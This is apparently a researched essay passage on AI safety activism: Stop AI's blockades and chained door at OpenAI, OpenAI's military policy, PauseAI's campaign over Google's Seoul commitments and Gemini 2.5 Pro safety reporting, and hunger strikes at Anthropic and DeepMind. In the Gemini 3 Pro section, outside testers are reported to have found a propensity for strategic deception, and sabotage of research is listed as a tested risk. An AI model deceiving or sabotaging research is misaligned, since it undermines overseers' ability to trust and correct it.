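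OpenAI conceded a clearer promise on surveillance to a worried public and its own staff, with the Pentagon's consent. It did not tighten the clause on autonomous weapons or give up the contract. Platformer wrote later that week that OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards, but the company's statement on the agreement lists no additions after 2 March.

In July 2026 OpenAI published general principles for its work with governments. It had held listening sessions with its staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Under these principles OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. But it does not rule out offensive military operations, and it will consider systems that help with targeting if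 they get closer scrutiny. It also does not think a person has to approve every action a weapon takes, provided that people have set limits on the type of target, the area and the duration.

In January 2024, by contrast, Felix said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons. OpenAI now says its approach has changed because AI, its safeguards and the threats to national security have all changed. That may be true, but the new approach also lets the company do business it once turned away. The organisers of the 2024 protest were right to expect that OpenAI would loosen its remaining military limits, though their evidence at the time was thin.

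Ordinary customers still face something close to the old ban. OpenAI's usage policy dated 21 October 2026, which takes effect a month later, forbids them to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and requires them to get OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose. OpenAI can also grant chosen partners exceptions to its rules. The Pentagon can therefore use OpenAI's models in ways the public policy forbids, and the most important terms are in contracts that the public cannot read in full.

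There is no sign that the February 2024 protest influenced any of this. OpenAI did not mention it when explaining its policies in October 2024 or its agreement and principles in 2026, and its military work grew throughout. In March 2026, Futurism recalled the protest as earlier opposition to OpenAI's military ties, but Platformer and Snappr News did not name PauseAI or Stop AI among the organisers of the new protest. OpenAI's concession was on domestic surveillance, which was not among the 2024 protesters' demands.

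## The blockades of OpenAI's doors, October 2024 to February 2025

In September 2024, seven months after he and Elmore led the February protest, Kirchner blocked a road outside another OpenAI office with Reichstadter, his co-founder at Stop AI. The group published its plan for repeated blockades in October, but the actions that led to criminal charges began in September. Stop AI listed these actions when it invited supporters to the two men's trial, then due to start on 6 January 2025. The last row of this table comes instead from press reports and trial evidence.

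| Date | Place in San Francisco | What protesters blocked | Who faced trial or arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 1515 3rd Street | The road in front of OpenAI | Kirchner and Reichstadter |
| 24 September 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance | Kirchner and Reichstadter |
| 21 October 2024 | 575 Florida Street | The entrance | Kirchner and Reichstadter |
| 22 February 2025 | 1455 3rd Street | The front door, with a chain and padlock | Three people arrested |

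Stop AI's list does not give the number of people at the three 2024 blockades or how long the blockades lasted. The sit-in on 21 October was to begin at noon. If Kirchner and Reichstadter had gone back after every release, as they intended, there should have been far more than three blockades by January. Others may have led to no charges, since Reichstadter later spoke of blocking the doors "from October to February". But by January the group was also holding lawful rallies. Before one at OpenAI on 10 January 2025, Stop AI told supporters that it did not plan to block a road or an entrance and would only hold signs.

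### The case for blocking doors

A week before the October sit-in, one of Stop AI's organisers explained the campaign in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, which he posted on two forums popular with people who worry about AI. He cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and he accused OpenAI and the government of ignoring them. But he admitted that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not feel strongly yet. The blockades were meant to show people who were already worried that they could do something about it.

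He also thought OpenAI was already doing harm by taking people's texts and images to build a machine that used enormous amounts of energy and produced disinformation and deepfakes. These complaints mattered to the legal plan because the necessity defence depends on an imminent harm, and he did not believe that AGI was imminent.

Some of the people who sat at the doors believed that human extinction could be near. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, spoke in November 2025 of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that she asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. If she is right about the timing, breaking a minor law is easy to justify, provided that it helps. The organiser's view leaves more time for lawful campaigning, and a sit-in is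 a less obvious remedy for deepfakes or copied texts.

His own argument that AGI would cause human extinction was about the very long run. He described AGI as a huge population of machines that kept changing its code and replacing its parts. The world would be too complicated for it to model fully, so it could never control all of its effects. The parts that survived and copied themselves best would come to dominate, and they would reshape their surroundings to suit hardware, which can tolerate temperatures and chemicals that kill people. He based his 99% figure on this process, which he thought would eventually prevail whatever goals the designers had given the machines.

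A reader answered that failures in semiconductor factories do not build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct errors. The organiser replied that factories need living workers and a human economy to supply them, which stops them from becoming too dangerous, while AGI that could maintain itself would need neither. This is a good reply, but it rules out only one safeguard. To reach 99% he also had to show that every other safeguard would fail, and the reader was right to doubt that an argument from evolution could justify that much certainty.

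### Objections and replies

The most practical criticism came from a reader who had clerked at an appeals court, who pointed out that even if a jury accepted the necessity defence, an acquittal in a trial court generally does not bind later courts. It might discourage prosecutors from bringing a similar case, but the group could face a new trial after every blockade. The organiser conceded that he too had doubted that one acquittal would protect them from later prosecution.

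The reader also expected the police to keep arresting the protesters and letting them go, because this is usually easier than taking peaceful people to trial. The organiser said this was already happening, but he would be surprised if the courts tolerated it for long. Within three months, two of his colleagues had a trial date.

Even a legal victory would not have stopped the police from removing protesters or OpenAI from suing them for damages. The organiser accepted removal as part of the protest. He had not thought about a lawsuit, and wondered whether it might be a serious risk or a useful chance to argue against OpenAI in public. He added that Kirchner had no money to pay damages.

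The two also disagreed about trespass. The reader said that many jurisdictions let an owner use reasonable force to eject trespassers, and that a small group would find it hard to block a headquarters without trespassing. The organiser thought the gates at Florida Street opened directly onto the public pavement, so people sitting there would not be on private land. That may have been true there, but the argument did not apply at 3rd Street, where Stop AI later moved its blockade.

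Other readers thought the group would alienate people who agreed with most of what it wanted. One feared that the 99% figure would force even PauseAI's supporters to distance themselves. Another quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who had read some of the work behind the argument and thought scientists would probably consider it "crankery". The organiser replied that Christiano had misread one conclusion and dismissed the whole project, and that people should check the reasoning instead of relying on an insider's opinion. The reply is fair, but few people outside a blockade will check a long argument about machine evolution, so the group's reputation was bound to matter.

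When a reader challenged the lower end of the 14 to 30 percent range in Stop AI's October press release, the organiser checked the survey and found that 14% was a mean. The reader said the median was 5%, which means that about half of the researchers had answered 5% or less. In its announcement for the February protest, Stop AI put the researchers' estimate at 19% and again left out the median.

One reader, tired of the tactics, predicted that after protests one year and barricades the next, someone would soon be throwing soup at a painting. He said such stunts made the cause look low-status and drove away people in Silicon Valley. Another reader gave the fullest reply, summarising the ideas of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In Hallam's view, someone who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has still thought about the cause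 and approved of it. He also holds that disruptive protest attracts the few people willing to take risks, who are worth more to a movement than many passive supporters. The authorities must then, he argues, either ignore the protesters, whose numbers keep growing, or overreact and win them sympathy.

The organiser had not considered that his group's messages might filter out uncommitted supporters, and found the idea interesting. He relied more on precedent, saying that the climate, civil rights and feminist movements had gradually increased both their numbers and their pressure on institutions. He preferred tactics with a record of success to fragile estimates of cost-effectiveness. Another reader rightly complained that the post spent much of its length on extinction without explaining why blocking a door would help. The organiser agreed that this explanation was missing and said that he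 and Kirchner were too busy to write it.

Hallam's argument also depends on the blockades growing. If the group stays small, the authorities have an easy third choice, which is to arrest a few people each time and carry on.

### The chained door on 22 February 2025

Stop AI invited people to a "legal protest" from 2 to 4 p.m. on 22 February, and 72 signed up. About 35 came, the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress reported from the scene in *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. The invitation did not mention a blockade, but before the protest the group said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, FOX LA reported in *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

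Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters were going to lock the doors, saying that a company should not exist if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat, put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. Then he and others sat down in front of the door.

OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. According to evidence at Kaufmyn's trial, summarised in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. Captain Sean Perdomo said the officers had also warned them about misdemeanour trespassing charges, which can carry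 up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine.

The police then arrested three of the five people at the entrance, one at a time, and cut the lock and chain with bolt cutters. Between them, the press reports name Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Derek Allen as arrested or detained. On his way to the police van, Allen told onlookers that they could do exactly what he was doing. The District Attorney's office wrote that officers "cited" those who refused to move, which is compatible with the reports of arrests because police in California often release people accused of misdemeanours with a citation to appear in court.

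The protesters chained the doors together and sat in front of them. Officers could lead each person away before dealing with the chain, which made their work much easier than if the protesters had chained themselves to the doors. Some later accounts make the protest sound more dramatic. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco office after activist threat raises alarm*, for example, says the protesters did chain themselves to the doors, but neither the trial evidence nor the reporters at the scene support this.

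The blockade cannot have interrupted much work, because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Stop AI had justified the tactic partly as a way to hamper OpenAI, but in practice it was mainly a way to get attention. The timing probably also made the blockade safer, since a chained exit could be deadly in a fire and many more people would have been inside on a weekday. Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, later said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety as a means to an end.

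Besides its usual demands that the government close OpenAI and permanently ban AGI, Stop AI wanted federal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and an FBI investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji.

### Suchir Balaji

Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in October 2024 that he thought the company had broken copyright law in training its models. On 26 November, San Francisco police found Balaji, who was 26, dead in his apartment with a gunshot wound to the head.

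The authorities initially ruled Suchir Balaji's death a suicide. His parents insisted that he was murdered, hired their own investigators and sued on 31 January to obtain the full police report. The police and medical examiners responded on 14 February, eight days before the protest, and upheld the ruling, according to Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) in *San Francisco police report officially rules OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death suicide*. The Week's *How did Suchir Balaji die* (2025) quotes the finding that there was "insufficient evidence" of homicide and reports that the police had closed the case. His parents did not accept this, and his mother, Poornima Ramarao, repeated her objections to reporters at the protest.

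Stop AI went further than the evidence allowed. The group wrote in its announcement that Balaji "was recently killed", and protesters chanted "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified" as they locked the doors. Kirchner was more careful with a reporter. He acknowledged the medical examiner's ruling, called the death very suspicious and said the group only wanted a full investigation to rule out that Balaji had been killed for speaking out.

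The announcement also complained that the police had decided the death was a suicide within 40 minutes of arriving. By the day of the protest, that conclusion also rested on the autopsy and a police investigation.

The group had some warning that this could hurt it. In October, a reader of its earlier press release had criticised it for including an unproven personal allegation against Altman, and asked whether the activists wanted a libel suit on top of their jail time. Balaji's case gave them a sympathetic subject and a family willing to stand with them, but his complaint about OpenAI concerned copyright and was not evidence that AGI would kill everyone. The demand for whistleblower protection was much stronger, because an employee who knows of a danger needs to be able to report it safely, regardless of how Balaji died.

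### How OpenAI responded

When Balaji died, OpenAI expressed condolences, called him a valued member of its team and said it had offered to help the police. It did not answer the protesters. FOX LA's report included no comment from the company on the protest or its demands, and OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked again in December 2025.

On 10 March 2025, sixteen days after the police cut the chain, Mayor Daniel Lurie spoke at the opening of OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay, the neighbourhood where the protest had taken place. The company left the police and the courts to deal with the protesters. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours over the chained door, and a jury convicted her in June 2026.

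## The June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind over the Seoul safety commitments

On 30 June 2025, four months after Stop AI chained OpenAI's front door, PauseAI staged a lawful protest in the form of a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI accused Google, DeepMind's owner, of breaking promises about safety testing it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It asked Google to keep those promises, a far smaller demand than Stop AI's.

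### What Google promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the commitments would help establish "important best practices on frontier AI safety". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

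The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy, has eight numbered paragraphs. Three of them matter most here:

- Paragraph I: companies will assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers, their home governments and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate.
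- Paragraph VII: companies will be open with the public about how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted outsiders, including their home governments.
- Paragraph VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models' risks.

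The companies also agreed to follow a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting what their models can do, where they fall short, and what people should and should not use them for.

The phrase "as appropriate" lets a company decide when an outside test is worth having, and "if at all" means that a company that allows no outside tests can comply by saying so. None of these passages sets a deadline for reporting on a new model. The text defines frontier AI but not deployment. It also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, could be involved only as one of the "other bodies".

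The most serious promise, in paragraph IV, is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below limits it set in advance. Outsiders can tell whether a company is keeping that promise only if it reports its test results, so a late report matters. Google had met the deadline for at least one of its Seoul promises, which was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It published its framework in May 2024, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

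### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led standard benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no safety report with the model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, written that week, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
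|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| 29 March | 4 | Free users of the Gemini app have access |
| 3 April | 9 | Google says there is no report because the model is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google will not say whether governments tested it |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
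| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but does not name them |
| 29 August | 157 | TIME reports the names of the testers |

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* dates free public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet, Gemini 2.5 Pro* reported that only paying subscribers could use the model in the Gemini app until 29 March. Both may be right, because people could also use it in Google AI Studio, a separate website. Either way, anyone could use the model free for at least 18 days before Google published a safety report on it.

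Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April why the company had not yet published a model card. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them before the production launch, and would publish the card at launch. She added that it had already run safety tests. But by 3 April Google had given the model to every user of the Gemini app, because it wanted to get it into "more people's hands asap", and TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

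Google had also told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported a week later, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google did not answer when the magazine asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. UK AISI had tested earlier generations of Gemini.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card of 16 April, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, ran to six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before it finished testing, and might still not have finished. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google now held back its results until a model reached all users.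 Google said it would publish a more detailed report with the final version, and one such report per model family (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

The longer document of 28 April showed that the delay had held back substantive safety findings. Google had found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It later wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to react. Further checks confirmed that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but the public had been using it for a month before any of the evidence was available to read.

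### Whether Google broke its word

Google has denied breaking the commitments. In April a spokesperson called the accusation "inaccurate", and in August the company said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The accusation is better supported for some commitments than for others.

Google has a reasonable defence on public reporting. It promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations, and it did, publishing a thin report 22 days after release and a fuller one after 34 days. Critics could reply that people expect such a report when they can start using the model, since afterwards it is too late to object. But none of the 16 signatories promised to publish by release day, as they could have done.

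An older pledge fits the complaint better. At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" more powerful than anything then available, and to include safety evaluations in them. This pledge has no deadline either, but it covers public releases, so Google could not avoid it by disputing what counts as deployment. PauseAI mentioned it but built its case on Seoul. That was sensible for a British campaign, since Britain had co-hosted the summit and President Trump's new administration had little interest in holding companies to promises they made to President Biden.

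The charge under paragraph I, on testing before deployment, is the hardest to prove. Google says it assessed the model before release, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The paragraph covers outside evaluations in a separate sentence, qualified by "should" and "as appropriate", and does not require them before deployment. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published that August, combined the two sentences into a single commitment to test "before deploying" with input from independent evaluators. But PauseAI was more careful in its own account of the dispute, claiming only that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I.

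Google's record looks worst on paragraph VIII, which committed it to explain how governments took part in its risk assessments, if they did at all. Saying that they took no part would have been enough. Instead, Google declined to answer a direct question in April, referred to unnamed "third-party external testers" at the end of that month, and did not say what part UK AISI had played until August. It gave a reporter neither a list for every model nor a general account of how it works with outsiders, which is arguably all the paragraph asks for. The purpose of the paragraph is to let the public know whether anyone independent has checked, so I would call this a breach, or at least a five-month failure to keep an easy promise.

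The exceptions in paragraph VII do little to justify Google's delay in naming its testers. Naming a government institute would not help anyone build a weapon, and when Google did name the testers, it did not suggest that the delay had protected any secret.

All of this assumes that Google deployed the model on 25 March, and Doshi's explanation implies that it did not. Her position has some merit, because a company that releases a rough version, learns from its users and then changes the model might have to write a safety report on something that nobody will be using in a month. But PauseAI says that the preview version Google released on 16 April was essentially the same model. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can also use an experimental model just as well as a finished one. If calling a model "experimental" were enough to postpone the commitments, a company could postpone them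 indefinitely. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that wanted the public to experiment with its vehicles and send in feedback when the brakes failed.

I find the argument about deployment easier to settle than the one about timing, because Google later abandoned part of its position. Doshi had said that the model card would come with the production launch, but Google published it in April while still calling the model a preview.

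### The protest on 30 June

PauseAI expected more than 100 people and afterwards described the protest as its biggest yet, though neither its own account nor the Islington Tribune's includes a turnout figure. The group had grown since the two-man protest at King's Cross in 2023. One campaigner, Louis Bergman, flew in from Philadelphia. The protesters held their mock trial outside the company's offices in Handyside Street.

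In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the group summed up its message as "Stick to your commitments" and called on the company to do three things:

1. Define deployment in the ordinary sense, so that a model is deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent testers took part, and exactly when they did their tests.

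These demands go beyond what Google had signed, since the Seoul text does not require a timeline or the dates of each test. PauseAI was asking Google to accept a stricter version of its promise, which would make the next dispute easier to settle. Its sign-up page made a different demand, that Google "conduct proper external testing" before releasing models. This would have been the most useful of the measures for safety, and it was also the one Google had most clearly avoided promising.

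On the same page, PauseAI said it still wanted a moratorium, but gave several reasons for asking for less. It conceded that existing models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but thought that competition would grow fiercer as models improved. It argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were low, nobody would be able to hold them to account when the risks were existential. It also wanted to protect the standing of the international summits and make it easier to pass laws later.

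A journalist could also check the narrow demand against a published text without having any view on whether AI will kill everyone. Even a refusal would help PauseAI, as evidence that voluntary promises do not work. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK made that argument when he told TIME that it was time for "real regulation". But a company that kept all its promises would weaken the case for replacing them with laws, a risk PauseAI was presumably willing to take.

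The protesters soon raised concerns beyond the Seoul commitments. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told Loubser, the Islington Tribune's reporter, that Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". She then talked about young German law graduates who could not find work. Bergman wanted AI companies to face the kind of regulation that meat packers and hairdressers do, and warned that the technology would kill everyone his listeners had ever met. Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, called that outcome "incredibly likely" if anyone built AI that people could not control. The article covered PauseAI's fears, but contained much less about paragraph VIII and nothing about the three demands.

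Google DeepMind did not comment on the day. By 4 July it had told the Tribune in a statement that it was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. The statement did not mention Seoul or address any of the three demands. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons, but the statement did not describe any particular change.

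### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI's British volunteers then emailed their members of parliament, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK released the letter on 29 August with 60 signatories, and the list later grew to 63. The letter repeated the three demands word for word and cited Hassabis's view that AGI might arrive within five years.

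The 63 signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. Only 14 sat in the House of Commons, far too few of its 650 members to pass a law. Another 22 were peers or bishops, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. TIME and Fortune accurately described the signatories as British lawmakers, but the term makes the group sound more powerful than it was. Gathering the signatures was still an impressive result for a small group of volunteers.

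Some of them wanted a law. Peter Kyle, technology secretary that summer, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require the leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Without a law, its own members of parliament wrote to Google DeepMind to ask about its voluntary commitments.

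In response to the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which Google had not previously named. The company also said that it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

UK AISI got access to the model only after its release, so it could not have warned Google, or anyone else, before hundreds of millions of people had it. Google's formal statement that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI" was true, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the checks came before release. Google did not say when the three private testers began, so some may have started earlier. Its answer also did not cover the American institute that Fortune had asked about in April, even though the United States is Google's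 home government under the commitments.

UK AISI had trouble getting early access to models before Google released this one. Around the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their systems before deployment. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

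### Why Google and not xAI

Other companies had done the same or worse. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a safety report on it when the letter came out. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, in February and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar complaints.

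Miller told TIME that PauseAI was also worried about other apparent violations, but had focused on Google because it was close by. DeepMind is headquartered in London, unlike xAI and Meta. Proximity explains the choice better than it answers the criticism, but there was also a decent strategic reason. Few people would have been surprised to hear that xAI was careless, whereas Google DeepMind had a better reputation for safety, and so more to lose, and most people did not know about its lapse.

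Some people who worry about AI disliked the letter for a different reason. They thought the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally before release, so a report on release day is already late. A strict deadline might also force safety staff to rush their tests. One critic suggested allowing a month after release. By that standard, Google's first card was on time and its fuller report was three days late, which makes the dispute look fairly minor. The campaign's defenders replied that their main complaint was about testing, not the report's date. Google had promised to assess its models before deployment, and a late, thin report that didn't mention outside testers suggested that it had not done this thoroughly.

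### What Google did with later models

One obvious test of the campaign is how Google handled its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google released it in November 2025 and published a safety report on it the same month.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 March 2025 | November 2025 |
| First safety report | 16 April 2025 | November 2025 |
| Outside testers, as the safety reports described them | None at first, then "third-party external testers" | "Third party evaluator(s)" |
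| Testers Google named elsewhere | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and UK AISI | Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode |
| When outsiders tested | UK AISI after release, others unknown | On an earlier version, dates unknown |

The new report was much more informative. Google described outside testers' work on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, on manipulation, and on whether the model might sabotage research. The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", though Google's experts thought it was too poor at hiding its actions to cause severe harm. Google also wrote that the outside findings had informed its decision about whether the model had reached a dangerous level. If so, the findings probably came before the release, as the lawmakers had wanted.

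The change is smaller when measured against the three demands. Google now says that it runs its main risk tests for a model's "first external deployment". That sounds close to PauseAI's definition, but Google does not say whether an experimental release would count. The safety report came out sooner, but I know of no published timeline that requires Google to be as prompt again. Google's accounts of the outside tests still did not name the evaluators, although the same report names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a separate laboratory trial that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

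A few weeks later, on 11 December, Isaac and Larter (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3, but gave no dates. In the same post on the company's site, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, they wrote that the company had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They did not say whether the institute had access to Gemini 3 before its public release.

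It is unclear whether Google met either of PauseAI's demands for the Gemini 3.5 models, which it announced at its 2026 developer conference. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026) quoted Doshi as saying that the company was evaluating for more than the traditional harms, but PauseAI's complaint was about when Google reports and who else takes part.

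Several things other than the protest could explain the better report on Gemini 3 Pro. Journalists and policy experts criticised Google within days of the March release, and Google had published both the model card and the longer update before PauseAI held its protest. Google had also revised its safety framework in February 2025, before the dispute began. It revised the framework again in September, a few weeks after the lawmakers' letter, but that was probably too soon for the letter to have prompted the changes.

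European law may have mattered more than any of these. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and Google had agreed to sign the accompanying code of practice. The code calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic" risks, document the results and involve independent evaluators. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report uses the EU's term rather than the language of the Seoul commitments when it refers to the company's "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes".

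The naming of the testers is easier to connect to PauseAI. Google did not name them from April through July, then identified them to TIME when the magazine was preparing a story about PauseAI's letter. In December it named the same three firms without a public request. Isaac and Larter were then announcing a new agreement with UK AISI, so they had their own reasons to discuss outside testing. The agreement gives the institute access to Google DeepMind's proprietary models for joint research, but their description of it includes no promise that UK AISI will get each new model before everyone else.

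## The September 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, three days after PauseAI UK released its letter to Hassabis, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him two days later. In that letter, lawmakers had asked Google to keep promises about testing, but the hunger strikers wanted the companies to stop building frontier models. The two in London asked only for a promise to stop if every rival stopped too.

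### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Most reports gave Reichstadter's age as 45. According to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), he had run a jewellery business in Florida before moving to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about AI. Morgan describes the first day of the strike, when Reichstadter brought a folding chair and a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He was then awaiting trial over the blockades at OpenAI. He may have already left Stop AI in August, which would make the strike his own project, but in an interview on the sixteenth day he was still explaining the group's founding principle and recommending its website (*Day 16 Hunger Strike*).

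He left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reported that he gave it to the security guard in the lobby on the first day. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) also dated it to the first day but said he delivered it to Amodei's desk, while Zhou gave the date as 2 September. Monday 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, so the guard may have taken the letter then and passed it on when the office reopened.

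In the letter, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. Reichstadter told Zhou that if Amodei was unwilling, Amodei should "meet with me face-to-face as a human being" and explain what gave him the right to put society in danger. The San Francisco Standard listed the explanation as one of three demands, but Reichstadter described it as the fallback. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. He also said he would go on until Amodei agreed to see him, so a meeting could have ended the strike without achieving its main aim of closing down most of what Anthropic does.

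He did not mention the meeting in the statement he posted on X on 3 September, which *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces. He addressed it to Anthropic's directors and employees as well as its management, and called on them to repair the harm they had already done and to make sure the public knew how dangerous the race was. He also asked everyone else who understood the risk to say so. The global halt he wanted was an agreement between the superpowers to prohibit advanced AI. He did not object to all AI, and told Business Insider that people could do great things with very limited systems.

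Trazzi, evidently the writer of a comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, thought Anthropic was a good target, although it seemed an odd one. Its founders had left OpenAI and made safety research part of the company's purpose, and Amodei had called AGI a "marketing term". Trazzi thought OpenAI would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner, because he had already been in trouble there. He also thought a hunger strike would start more arguments inside Anthropic than inside other companies, because many of its employees cared about safety. He believed that such employees and Amazon had been the two main pressures on Anthropic in 2024, when it was deciding what to say about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Amodei also claimed to have done more than any other head of an AI laboratory to tell the public about the risks, so he would look inconsistent if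 he treated the striker badly.

PauseAI had used much the same reasoning in June to pick Google over xAI, and it has the same drawback. If protesters always choose the company most likely to be embarrassed, they give the others a reason to say less, because a chief executive who never mentions extinction is less likely to be targeted than one who talks about it openly.

Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. On 12 September Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him at a protest about immigration, sat with him and said she might begin her own strike. Her worries included jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use. In the interview on day 16 he said that he couldn't live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster". He compared his cause with the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his account the arrest of 5,000 schoolchildren changed the country's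 opinion and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. But Birmingham had thousands of marchers, whom police attacked in front of cameras, whereas Reichstadter was one man on a chair on Howard Street, and the company could leave him there.

### Trazzi and Sheremet outside Google DeepMind

Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024. By 2025 he was making films and short videos about AI policy. He said he had come to support Reichstadter, who told Wilkins that the two had not planned the protests together.

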